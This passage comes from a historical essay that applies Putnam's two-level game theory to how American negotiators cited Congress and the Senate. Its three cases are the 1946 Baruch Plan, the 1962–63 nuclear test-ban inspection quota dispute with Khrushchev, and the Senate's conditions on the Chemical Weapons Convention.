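The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm Baruch without a hearing once Baruch had made two promises in writing. He would accept no treaty and reveal no secrets unless safeguards were in place, and he would make no agreement without Congress's approval. The second promise ruled out an executive agreement on the president's authority alone.

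Wu thinks the administration chose Baruch because it believed he could give it more freedom to negotiate. Congress was nervous about atomic secrets, and Baruch was rich, famous and trusted by both parties. In Putnam's terms, a negotiator whom senators trusted could enlarge the American win-set (the range of agreements that would pass at home), but senators trusted Baruch partly because he had promised to be careful.

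Congress added a legal limit that summer with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1. The Act prohibited exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards were in place. An American negotiator who refused to reveal more could now point to a statute, much like the officials in Schelling's tariff example.

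The Act left the terms of a treaty open, however. If the Senate or Congress approved an international arrangement that conflicted with the Act, the arrangement would take precedence. Truman (1946) had asked for something similar in February, writing that the new domestic atomic commission should be able to carry out international agreements at once. So the law limited what Americans could disclose before ratification, but it didn't require them to insist on punishment that no country could veto.

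Britain had already learned that the United States might not keep its promises about atomic energy. In secret agreements of 1943 and 1944, Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill cooperation during the war and full collaboration after it. When the British asked for help with production plants in April 1946, Truman replied that the commitment covered only basic science. His main reason, by Wu's account, was that such an arrangement could not stay secret under the UN Charter and would clash with the coming talks on international control. The Atomic Energy Act then made it illegal to honor the agreements as Britain understood them. The law now required a refusal that the president had first chosen, and a partner looking back would have had trouble separating his choice from the legal obligation.

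The Soviet government could follow much of the domestic argument in the news. In October 1945, TASS reported from Washington that one camp wanted to keep the "secret" of the bomb, another wanted international control, and both said Truman agreed with them (*Reactions to Truman's Message to Congress About the Atomic Bomb*). Wu suspects that the secrecy debate and the resulting restrictions made other governments doubt that the United States would ever give up its monopoly.

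### What Baruch told the Soviets

Baruch mentioned ratification on June 14. He told the Commission that his country would make its full contribution, "subject of course to our constitutional processes" and to an adequate system of control. He also said that the United States would explain its proposals during the talks but that further disclosures depended on "effective ratification of the treaty". Gromyko therefore knew that a treaty would need an American vote. But Baruch didn't say that the Senate would reject a treaty that kept the veto, or that it would insist on any other specific term. He also didn't say that Congress would vote on each stage.

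The Soviets could also read the letter that Acheson (1946) and his committee had sent to Byrnes in March with the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In a passage that Wu quotes, the committee explained that the plan would require the United States to stop making bombs at some point, but that the decision on when "must be made by our Government under its constitutional processes". The passage does not mention Congress. A reader in Moscow would have learned that the Americans meant to keep this decision for themselves, but not what terms the Senate might accept.

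Baruch appealed to world opinion in his speech. He said the peoples whom the delegates served would have no faith in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb, and that they wanted enforceable sanctions. To use opinion as Schelling's union leaders do, he would have had to say that Americans in particular would refuse a weaker treaty. Instead he claimed to know what all peoples wanted, including the Soviet people, and this was unlikely to persuade Gromyko.

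In the later UN exchanges on stages and the veto that Wu describes, the Americans made legal and technical arguments and appealed to fairness. They argued that giving up the veto in atomic cases would not violate the UN Charter's principle of unanimity, since countries would join the treaty freely. In a public speech in October, Baruch asked why America alone should disarm as a gesture of good will. Wu gives no example of an American citing the Senate in these disputes, though one may have done so in a private conversation with a Soviet delegate.

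Vladimir Dekanozov (1946), a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told Stalin in November that the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, wanted to see him about atomic control and had said that President Truman attached great importance to it.

Truman had also made it harder for anyone to blame Congress. According to the Truman Library's transcript (1946), he said at a press conference on June 20 that Baruch had stated American policy at the president's direction. When a reporter asked whether his endorsement extended to the veto provisions, Truman replied, "Including all the provisions which are in it." Blaming the legislature works only if the other side thinks the executive would concede if the legislature allowed it, and Truman had just said publicly that he wanted these terms himself.

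### What the Americans told one another

Baruch did cite senators to other Americans. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) record a discussion on August 22 between his delegation and senior US officers. John Hancock, a banker and one of Baruch's chief aides, asked the officers whether they had any concerns about proceeding by stages, and they raised none. Baruch then said that Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg had been "most emphatic on the need to proceed by stages". Connally chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Vandenberg was its leading Republican.

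A detail from Admiral Richmond Turner shows Vandenberg's influence. The UN resolution that created the Commission called for its work to proceed by stages, which could have meant that only the talks would be staged. After Vandenberg demanded a clarification, Byrnes insisted that countries would set up the control authority itself by stages. The Senate had affected American policy on this point before Baruch met Gromyko.

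At the same meeting, Hancock described how he had handled Gromyko's complaint that the American plan was a take-it-or-leave-it offer. He had avoided the word "compromise" so that he would neither confirm the charge nor imply that the United States would bend. A negotiator could obviously have said here that he was willing to compromise but the Senate was not. Hancock told the officers that the delegation had no intention of compromising on basic principles, since the plan was the minimum for a workable system of control.

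Hancock worried that public opinion might shift the other way and Americans would come to condemn the use and manufacture of the bomb. He asked whether the delegation should act to prevent this. Groves thought a public debate unwise but favored doing what they could privately. They were treating public opinion as a possible threat to their position that they might be able to manage.

Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace publicly called for more cooperation with the Soviet Union and criticized the plan, and Truman demanded his resignation on September 20. According to the editors' notes to Baruch's *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch accused Wallace of misinformation or distortion, and Wallace blamed the impasse on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance. Wu reports that Baruch thought Wallace was undermining him at the UN. Putnam's theory suggests he might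 have been right to worry, because when a cabinet member publicly favors softer terms, the other side has reason to wait for American policy to change.

Baruch's team was also unsure how firmly the public would support enforcement. In April, Oppenheimer had told them that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. Hancock was skeptical in *Memorandum of Conversation*, because everyone had known before the war that Germany and Japan were rearming, and other countries had done little. He called this the crux of the issue. If he was right, a promise of certain punishment might have been useful partly to bind the United States, though he did not draw that conclusion in his note.

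Other officials never accepted Baruch's emphasis on punishment. In late June, Doyle advised Acheson that it was unwise even to take up enforcement yet (*Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, 1946). In November, Ross, an adviser to the US delegation at the UN, recorded Acheson's own objections in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson said that no treaty could make punishment of a great power automatic. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, he said, the world would divide into two blocs and there would be war, which was the same danger they faced without a treaty. "Let's not kid the American people along," he said. Herbert Swope, a member of Baruch's own delegation, was by then sick of the veto issue and wanted to get away from it.

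A few days later, Acheson discussed the Commission's forthcoming report with Hancock and another of Baruch's aides, Franklin Lindsay. Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946) describes a proposal to present the American and Soviet positions side by side. The Soviets would not have to reject the plan in public, so they might find it easier to change their minds later. Schelling recommended this ten years later as a way to help an opponent retreat. Lindsay does not mention the Senate in his note.

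### Whose terms were they?

This evidence can be read as showing that Baruch faced a real constraint and reported it honestly. That reading fits the stages and the limits on disclosure, since Connally and Vandenberg cared about both, Baruch had made a written promise, and after August 1 the law restricted what he could reveal. The Senate would probably have rejected an offer to destroy the bombs first and arrange control later, although it never voted on one.

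The idea that Baruch used Congress as leverage does not fit the dispute over the veto. Baruch proposed removing the veto, and the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed his idea of sanctions when he met with them. He pressed Byrnes to accept his position and eventually won Truman's approval. He briefed the Senate's atomic energy committee two days before his speech, and its members seemed to welcome the plan, which Truman had already approved.

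The Senate's attitude to the veto makes it even less likely that Congress was behind this demand. American officials had wanted a veto over military action when they helped write the UN Charter, partly because they assumed that Congress would never let an international body send American troops to war without US consent. In 1948 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee still defended the veto over enforcement on similar grounds. A treaty with Baruch's clause might have lost votes in the Senate. One senator on the atomic energy committee also urged Baruch to ask for less, telling him to "stick to his knitting" when he wanted to extend the talks to all weapons.

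A second possibility is that Baruch cited Congress to win arguments in Washington. There is little direct evidence for this either. The officers who heard him quote Connally and Vandenberg already agreed with him about stages. In his dispute with Acheson and Lilienthal over punishment, he argued that their plan gave too little security and that Americans should know how little its warning was worth. His reputation in Congress may still have helped him, since the administration had appointed him largely for it and a public break with him could have endangered any treaty. In November, Acheson and two colleagues agreed that Baruch should get the vote he wanted in the Commission, despite Acheson's low opinion of his approach. Ross's memorandum doesn't give fear of Congress as their reason, so it is only a guess that this influenced them.

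The evidence supports only part of the third reading, that Congress was a cover for terms Baruch would have demanded anyway. He clearly wanted the terms, as did Truman, who wrote to him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. But Baruch does not seem to have used Congress as a cover, because he presented punishment and the end of the veto as his government's own convictions.

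The British philosopher Bertrand Russell later blamed Congress more directly. In the first years after the war, he had hoped that the United States could use its atomic monopoly, and even the threat of war, to make the Soviets accept international control (Perkins, 1994). He afterward thought less of the Baruch Plan and charged that Congress had insisted on clauses it was known the Russians would reject.

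Russell was partly right about the stages, because Vandenberg pushed for them and the Soviets objected to the timing. But Truman's advisers also wanted them, and in December 1945 the Soviet government had accepted the general principle of separate stages in return for placing the Commission under the Security Council. Russell was probably wrong about who insisted on the veto clause, which the Soviets attacked most openly.

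He was closer to the truth in suggesting that some Americans expected the Soviets to refuse. Oppenheimer told Baruch's team in April that the proposed system was "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". He wanted to make an honorable offer and see whether the Soviets would cooperate. However, Oppenheimer was talking about the plan he had helped write, before Baruch added punishments and proposed ending the veto.

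### Why the Soviet Union did not concede

The two governments disagreed widely about when the United States should give up its atomic bombs. Gromyko proposed three months after an agreement. Groves thought the stages would need at least five years, and Truman would not give up the bombs until he was sure that international control worked. These were negotiating positions, so the terms each side would actually have accepted may have been closer. But neither side found a date, or even a definition of "destruction", that both could accept.

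The order of steps also made the plan a poor bargain for the Soviets. They would have had to accept a survey of their uranium and admit foreigners with authority over their plants, in return for American disarmament at some later date. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the Soviets could also read, assured Americans that their country would be ahead if the system broke down in the meantime, because all the operating plants were in the United States.

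Baruch had little to gain from talking about Congress. The tactic depends on the other side's confidence in the present offer, and the Soviets already doubted that the United States would carry it out. Reminding them that senators were anxious about every stage would have given them another reason for doubt, and doubts about each stage compound. As an illustration, suppose there were five stages, and Stalin thought each had a 90 percent chance of going ahead once the previous one was complete. The chance of completing all five would be about 59 percent (0.9^5). At 80 percent a stage, it would be about 33 percent.

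An assurance from Congress that the United States would give up its bombs once the safeguards worked might have helped, but Baruch had none to offer. The US delegation had not decided whether bombs should exist after the transition. At the August meeting, Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its stockpile, and he wanted the Joint Chiefs of Staff consulted before it made one. The US Navy had also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, less than a month after the talks opened, and Wu thinks this may have added to Soviet doubts.

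Stalin also had an alternative to an agreement. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Soviet documents, he had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. A treaty on American terms would have stopped that program while the United States still had its weapons. Without a treaty, he could expect to have his own in a few years. The Soviets tested a bomb in 1949, but American estimates of how long they would need had ranged from five to twenty-five years. Officials who believed the longer estimates would have thought Stalin needed a deal much more than he did. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

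Stalin did adjust his public position. In October 1946, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviets' "passive defense" made them look opposed to any verification. In early November, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding inspection bodies. Stalin agreed within two days. He changed his position because of embarrassment at the UN, and the US Senate played no part. But the new bodies would have operated within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Soviets later accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants.

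The Soviets offered another opening in 1947 when they proposed that the control authority make some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu, drawing on the arms control historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, thinks the Americans should have explored what this meant, since it could have moved the discussion from the Security Council veto to the less sensitive question of how the authority would run itself. She blames Baruch for refusing to, but he had resigned by then.

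### The vote of December 31 and the historians' dispute

Baruch tried to put more pressure on the Soviets by isolating them. *Memorandum by Mr. John G. Ross* reports that in late October Baruch wanted a vote in the Commission by November 15 and expected to win it 10 to 2. Acheson doubted that Baruch had the ten votes, and said he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position.

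On December 5 Baruch introduced his recommendations for the Commission's report to the Security Council. When Gromyko asked for time to consider them, Baruch gave him three days, according to Time's *The Inflexibles*. The magazine was skeptical of the talk of punishment, since a country immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too. The Soviet representative then took no part in discussing the draft, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (1946).

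The Commission approved the report on December 31 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *Creating the Postwar World*, its political recommendations differed only slightly from Baruch's text. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Baruch resigned within days. Time's *Atomic Diplomacy* reported that Byrnes, whose department took over from Baruch, had never thought abolishing the veto all-important. The talks continued without agreement until November 1949, two months after the world learned of the first Soviet atomic test.

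Historians disagree about whether success was ever possible. Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson's effort had succeeded. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) holds both governments responsible, since Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty and neither Truman nor Baruch would compromise. Bechhoefer criticizes Baruch more narrowly, arguing that the fight over the veto let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason", without having to explain what kind of control they would accept.

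Wu also discussed a bolder suggestion by Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a 1970 history of the negotiations. Lieberman thought Stalin might have admitted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognized Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu answered that nobody could prove or disprove this at the time. Soviet documents published since then make it seem doubtful, because they show Stalin and Molotov taking great care over their public proposals while the bomb program went ahead. But they don't show how Stalin would have responded to such an offer, since Truman never made one.

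## The test-ban inspection quota, 1962–1963: a concession won and trust lost

In 1962 American negotiators told the Soviets what the Senate would refuse, which Baruch had seldom, if ever, done in 1946. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, responded that December with a concession of two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory, believing that President John F. Kennedy needed them to get a nuclear test ban through the Senate. Kennedy wanted at least eight. Khrushchev later withdrew the offer, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspecting.

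### Why the number mattered

Distant instruments could usually detect a nuclear explosion in the air or under water. An underground explosion was harder to identify because it shakes the earth much like an earthquake. According to an *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the United States and Britain said in April 1962 that their instruments could record and locate a disturbance but in "a great many cases" couldn't tell whether it was natural. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for traces of a test.

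The Soviet government saw such visits as an opening for spies. According to another of the Office's notes, when the American ambassador discussed military matters and disarmament with Khrushchev in July 1962, Khrushchev kept mentioning the U-2, the American spy plane that Soviet forces had shot down two years earlier.

An annual quota was a compromise between inspecting every suspicious event and inspecting none. Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate at the Geneva disarmament conference, explained how the United States arrived at its figures in a letter that the State Department filed as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists had said their country had no more than 60 unidentified events a year, and American scientists thought there were many more. According to Dean (1963), the United States wanted one inspection for every five events, which meant 12 inspections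 for 60 events and 20 for 100.

Suppose 60 unidentified events occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. They would have a 20 percent chance of visiting the test site with 12 inspections, 13 percent with eight and 5 percent with three. A government developing new weapons would probably want several tests. If six of the 60 events were tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be about 75 percent with 12 inspections, 59 percent with eight and 28 percent with three.

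Real inspectors might do better than this because they would pick the most suspicious events, but they might also visit the right place and find nothing. Dean also argued against a quota of two or three because the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve, and so would hesitate to use more than one.

### What Dean told Kuznetsov

On August 15, 1962, Dean and two colleagues met Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in Dean's hotel room in Geneva. According to the delegation's cable, *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16*, the Americans said verification had to give some confidence to members of Congress and the public as well as to officials. Kuznetsov replied that the problem was entirely political. He turned down an offer to send American scientists to Moscow and said the Soviet government alone would decide whether to invite inspectors.

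The mention of Congress was plausible. A month later, a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis opened hearings on *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962). Its witness list included the secretary of state and William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency.

In a letter of September 28, Khrushchev (1962) offered to allow two or three automatic seismic stations on Soviet territory, partly to give the American public confidence that all sides would behave honestly. These unmanned "black boxes" would record tremors without the Soviet Union having to let foreigners in. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the stations would still need "a modest number of on-site inspections" to supplement them.

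Dean and Kuznetsov met again in New York in late October and on November 7. The Soviets later said that at the first meeting, on October 30, Dean had suggested that two to four inspections a year would be acceptable. The Americans denied it, but their accounts differ from each other. Dean wrote his from memory in February 1963. Foster read out the official version at Geneva on March 1, and the delegation cabled it home as *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*.

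| Meeting | Dean's letter | Foster's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Late October | Kuznetsov asked about two or three inspections by invitation. Dean said "emphatically no", but promised to be reasonable if the Soviets accepted obligatory inspection. | Kuznetsov rejected all inspections. Dean said the United States had "a small number" in mind and gave no figure. |
| November 7 | Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev allowing no more than two or three. Dean asked for something nearer eight to ten. | Kuznetsov read out a position that still excluded inspections. Dean said the United States might accept eight to ten. |

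The two accounts agree that Dean never went below eight. They also suggest that the trouble may have started with the word "small." According to Dean's letter, Kuznetsov reminded him on November 7 that Dean had earlier spoken of a "small" number, and Dean then decided to explain what "small" meant. If Kuznetsov had already mentioned two or three, as Dean recalled, he could easily have taken "small" to mean about that many.

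### Khrushchev's offer and Kennedy's reply

Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on December 19, after the Cuban missile crisis had made both men more eager for an agreement. He repeated the claim that Dean had called two to four inspections sufficient. He also wrote that, as he understood it, Kennedy could not persuade the Senate to ratify a test ban without some minimum number of inspections. If that was the only obstacle, Khrushchev was willing to help by accepting two or three a year.

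The archives probably contain few clearer cases of a government conceding because of another country's legislature. Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and said so again on January 7, writing that he had agreed to them "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences".

Kennedy's reply of December 28 began warmly, but then said that inspections were essential "not just because of the concern of our Congress" but also because a reliable agreement depended on them (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Khrushchev had offered to solve Kennedy's problem with the Senate, and now learned that Kennedy shared the Senate's objection.

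Kennedy also corrected the number of inspections. Dean had told him that the only figure Dean had given Kuznetsov was between eight and ten, already down from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. Kennedy had hoped the Soviet Union would make an equal move from the two or three it had indicated "some time ago".

Khrushchev and Kennedy measured concessions from different starting points. The Soviet Union had earlier accepted inspection in principle but rejected it in November 1961, and Kuznetsov rejected it again in August 1962. By Khrushchev's count, he was therefore moving from zero inspections to three. Kennedy started from the older Soviet offer, and by that measure Khrushchev had not moved, while the United States had given up at least four inspections.

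American and Soviet officials held ten meetings that January in New York and Washington, with the British joining partway through. They exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise, but made no progress on the main issue. The Soviets ended the talks on January 31. A State Department briefing the next day, quoted in the Office of the Historian's note on the meetings, interpreted this as an attempt to get better terms by moving the talks back to Geneva, where other countries might put pressure on Washington.

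The United States soon lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In a joint letter in April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). They suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in one year and fewer in another.

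They also described a disagreement about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to start with the number of inspections and thought the rest would be easy. Kennedy and Macmillan wouldn't settle the number until they knew how the inspections would work, since three thorough inspections might be worth more than seven that the host could obstruct. But for Khrushchev, discussing procedures first meant making further concessions about access to Soviet territory with no assurance that three inspections would be enough.

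### Khrushchev's own ratifiers

When Norman Cousins visited his Black Sea retreat in April 1963, Khrushchev described how the offer had embarrassed him. Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, carried private messages between Washington, Moscow and the Vatican. According to his book, *The Improbable Triumvirate*, Khrushchev said he had told the Council of Ministers that three inspections would bring a treaty. He had explained that inspections were not needed, but that the American Congress believed they were and the president could not get a treaty ratified without them. The ministers asked if he was sure, and he said yes. Then the Americans asked for eight. Khrushchev told Cousins that he had been made to look foolish and would not let it happen again.

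Cousins had heard something similar from Zhukov, a Soviet official whom Khrushchev had told him to see on his December 1962 trip. Secretary of State Rusk recorded Cousins's report in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", and that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had also told him two or three inspections would be enough. The timing is odd because Kennedy did not formally answer Khrushchev's offer until December 28. Zhukov may have meant Dean's refusal in November, which would fit Dean's account better than Foster's, or Cousins may have heard the complaint later.

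In Putnam's terms, the Americans had pointed to their ratifiers, and Khrushchev had used the same argument to persuade his own. He told his colleagues that the Senate would ratify a treaty with three inspections, although no American with authority to speak for the Senate had said so. When the forecast proved wrong, the next concession became harder, because he could hardly go back to the same colleagues and promise that five would be enough. American pressure had got him to accept inspections in principle, but what followed probably narrowed the range of deals he could get approved in Moscow.

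The two governments had signed nothing and the Senate had not voted, so the failure was not a case of involuntary defection. Khrushchev still suffered some of the harm that a failed ratification would have caused, because he had spent political capital at home on a bargain that was never made.

How much Khrushchev suffered is uncertain, because nearly all the evidence comes from him and people close to him, who had reason to exaggerate. Zhukov told Cousins that the Chairman "has to have some results for his policy" of seeking agreements with the West, and that without them Soviet policy would change. He called this a statement of political fact rather than a threat. An American official might have said the same about the Senate. Putnam doubted that dictators could convincingly claim to be constrained at home, but Kennedy seems to have taken Khrushchev's constraints seriously. According to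 Cousins, Kennedy remarked that he and Khrushchev were in much the same position, since hard-liners in both countries regarded any step toward agreement as appeasement.

### Misunderstanding, overreach or bluff

In a private message to Khrushchev in April 1963, Kennedy wrote that there had been "an honest misunderstanding". He said that his government had never adopted the lower number and that his senior representatives had assured him they never suggested it, but that he respected Khrushchev's representatives too. Foster had already conceded in Geneva that Dean's remarks might have been misunderstood.

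Foster also reported that after the meeting of November 7, a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev went to Alexander Akalovsky, the American who had accompanied Dean, to check the figures. Timerbaev repeated "eight to ten" and Akalovsky confirmed it. If this is right, some Soviet officials knew the American figure six weeks before Khrushchev wrote his letter, which makes the misunderstanding harder to explain. Perhaps nobody told Khrushchev, or perhaps he heard and assumed that the Americans would come down, as they had before.

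That assumption would have been reasonable. The United States had asked for 12 to 20 inspections, then eight to ten, then seven, within about a year. The Americans attributed the reductions largely to better instruments, which left fewer events unidentified. Kuznetsov, who regarded the issue as political, could just as well have seen them as bargaining concessions. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that the Americans also disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed. If the Senate did have a minimum, Khrushchev would have had difficulty inferring it from the American figures.

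Dean may have contributed by giving numbers too readily. By his own account, he had been instructed to avoid them until the Soviets accepted obligatory inspection. He gave one on November 7, before they had accepted it, because he had already said "small" and thought he should explain himself. This was far from a promise of two to four, but he had revealed a lower figure before getting anything in return, in a private conversation with no agreed record. Wiesner may have gone further, if Zhukov reported him correctly. But Zhukov's claim reached Rusk secondhand, and the assurances Kennedy received from his "senior representatives" contradict it.

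An American bluff seems less likely. If Dean had meant to use a false number to lure Khrushchev into accepting inspections, he would have had no reason to give the true one a week later and let Akalovsky confirm it. The claim about Congress was probably true as well, at least in general terms. Senators were already examining the administration's arms control policy, and in 1963 many of them wanted assurances before they would approve even a treaty that required no inspections. Nobody ever found out whether they would have rejected three inspections but accepted seven.

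The Soviets may have been bluffing instead. Three was their own earlier number, so Khrushchev didn't need Dean to suggest it. By attributing it to an American, he could present it as a deal that Washington had already agreed to. He had tried something similar in September, writing that Kennedy "now" seemed to accept in principle a moratorium on underground tests, which the United States had been resisting. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (1962) shows that Kennedy read that sentence aloud to his advisers the next day. The evidence against a bluff is that Khrushchev kept making the same complaint in private, where it had no propaganda value, and that it made him look gullible.

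The American records do not show what Kuznetsov reported to Moscow after October 30, but they fit best with a misunderstanding to which both sides contributed. The Americans had made clear that they needed inspections without saying how many would satisfy the Senate, and Khrushchev filled in a number that suited him. Fourteen years later, US negotiators in the Panama Canal talks were more precise. They set a limit based on toll revenue, from which the Panamanians could work out which demands were hopeless.

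### A treaty without inspections

To get around the inspection problem, President Dwight Eisenhower had suggested to Khrushchev in 1959 that they begin by banning tests in the atmosphere, where violations were easier to detect. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one banning tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, and the other banning all tests. At the time, Khrushchev would accept the narrower ban only with a moratorium on underground tests.

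Khrushchev's first response to the joint letter of April 1963 was discouraging, but on June 10 Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, as Meisler (1963) reported in *Big 3 OK A-Ban Talks In Moscow*.

The talks opened on July 15. Averell Harriman, who led the American side, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev began by withdrawing his offer of two or three inspections and would not now agree to even one. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared the assurance to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and not the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev said it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

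Khrushchev was ready to sign the narrower ban at once and no longer asked for a moratorium. He wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but Harriman soon concluded that he would sign without one. The negotiators initialed the treaty ten days later, and the three foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on August 5.

Since the treaty allowed underground tests, the governments no longer had to agree on how many inspections would catch a violation. Khrushchev did not have to ask his colleagues to accept inspections again, and Kennedy did not have to tell the Senate that seven were enough. Both also gave up the comprehensive ban they had said they wanted. Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would satisfy people who feared contamination of the air but would not stop the arms race.

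### What Kennedy gave the Joint Chiefs

The Senate still had to approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and many senators wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services. In August the Chiefs said they could support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards: an extensive program of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets broke the treaty, and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy accepted all four, and in September he confirmed them in a letter to the Senate leaders of both parties.

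He used the same letter to answer other fears. In a debate preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* file, Senator Vance Hartke mentioned that some people thought the treaty would prevent the United States from using nuclear weapons in a war. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that it would not, and that Kennedy's letter made this very clear. Fulbright also answered a claim that the Soviets had broken 50 of their 52 agreements, saying that, outside Berlin, they had violated relatively few solemn treaties since Stalin's death (the exchange is on another page in the CIA's files).

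On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, with 14 more votes than it needed. Stennis voted against it. The treaty took effect on October 10, when the three governments deposited their instruments of ratification.

The safeguards were a concession to the armed services and the senators who trusted them, and they enlarged Kennedy's win-set. He did not have to ask Khrushchev for anything, because everything the Chiefs wanted was compatible with the treaty's text. But the first safeguard committed the United States to continuing the tests that the inspection quota had been meant to end. American tests after the treaty were all underground, and they outnumbered those before it. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and the Senate rejected that treaty in 1999.

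## The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–1998: terms changed after signature

Some of what Congress demanded for the Chemical Weapons Convention disadvantaged other countries, whereas Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs had not disadvantaged the Soviet Union. The United States signed the convention in January 1993. Over the next six years the Senate attached 28 conditions to it, and Congress passed a law that gave foreign inspectors less access to American sites than the treaty provides. The negotiations were over by then, so other governments could not ask for anything in return.

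### What the convention requires

The convention bans making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and members must destroy any they have. It took effect on April 29, 1997, and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Because many ingredients of poison gas also have peaceful uses, the OPCW's inspectors visit private factories as well as military depots.

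The treaty sorts the chemicals that worry governments most into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it does, such as phosgene, a First World War weapon now used to make plastics. Governments must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and inspectors make routine visits to check the declarations. For Schedule 3 chemicals, the threshold is 30 metric tons of production a year for declaration and 200 for inspection.

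A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Under Article IX, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member "shall permit" such inspections. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to block it.

This was originally an American idea. In 1984 Vice President George Bush went to Geneva to propose inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), the arms control analyst Amy Smithson recalls that the proposal shocked other governments, since no arms control treaty yet included even routine inspections. By 1991 the United States and three allies were proposing a milder version that gave the inspected country more ways to protect sensitive sites. The final text lets that country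 cover equipment or remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

### Helms and the 28 conditions

Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed the treaty and became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, two years after the United States signed it. He and his allies argued that the worst offenders would refuse to join or would cheat, and that inspections would burden American companies and expose their secrets.

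The Senate nearly voted on the treaty in September 1996, during the presidential campaign. The Republican candidate, Bob Dole, then wrote to senators warning about "illusory" arms deals, and the White House withdrew the treaty from consideration to keep it from becoming an election issue.

Supporters faced a deadline of April 29, 1997, when the treaty would take effect with or without the United States because enough other countries had ratified it. Putnam's theory assumes that rejection means no deal, but the senators were deciding whether to join a treaty that would exist anyway. Staying out would have left the United States without a vote in the OPCW, and the treaty also restricts members' trade in some chemicals with nonmembers. The main American chemical industry association wanted ratification and called the inspection burdens "reasonable and acceptable".

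Helms submitted a resolution of ratification on April 17, and the U.S. Senate (1997) amended it and approved it on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. Dole had by then changed his mind and appeared at the White House to support the treaty. President Bill Clinton wrote to the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if other member countries used it to spread chemical weapons technology.

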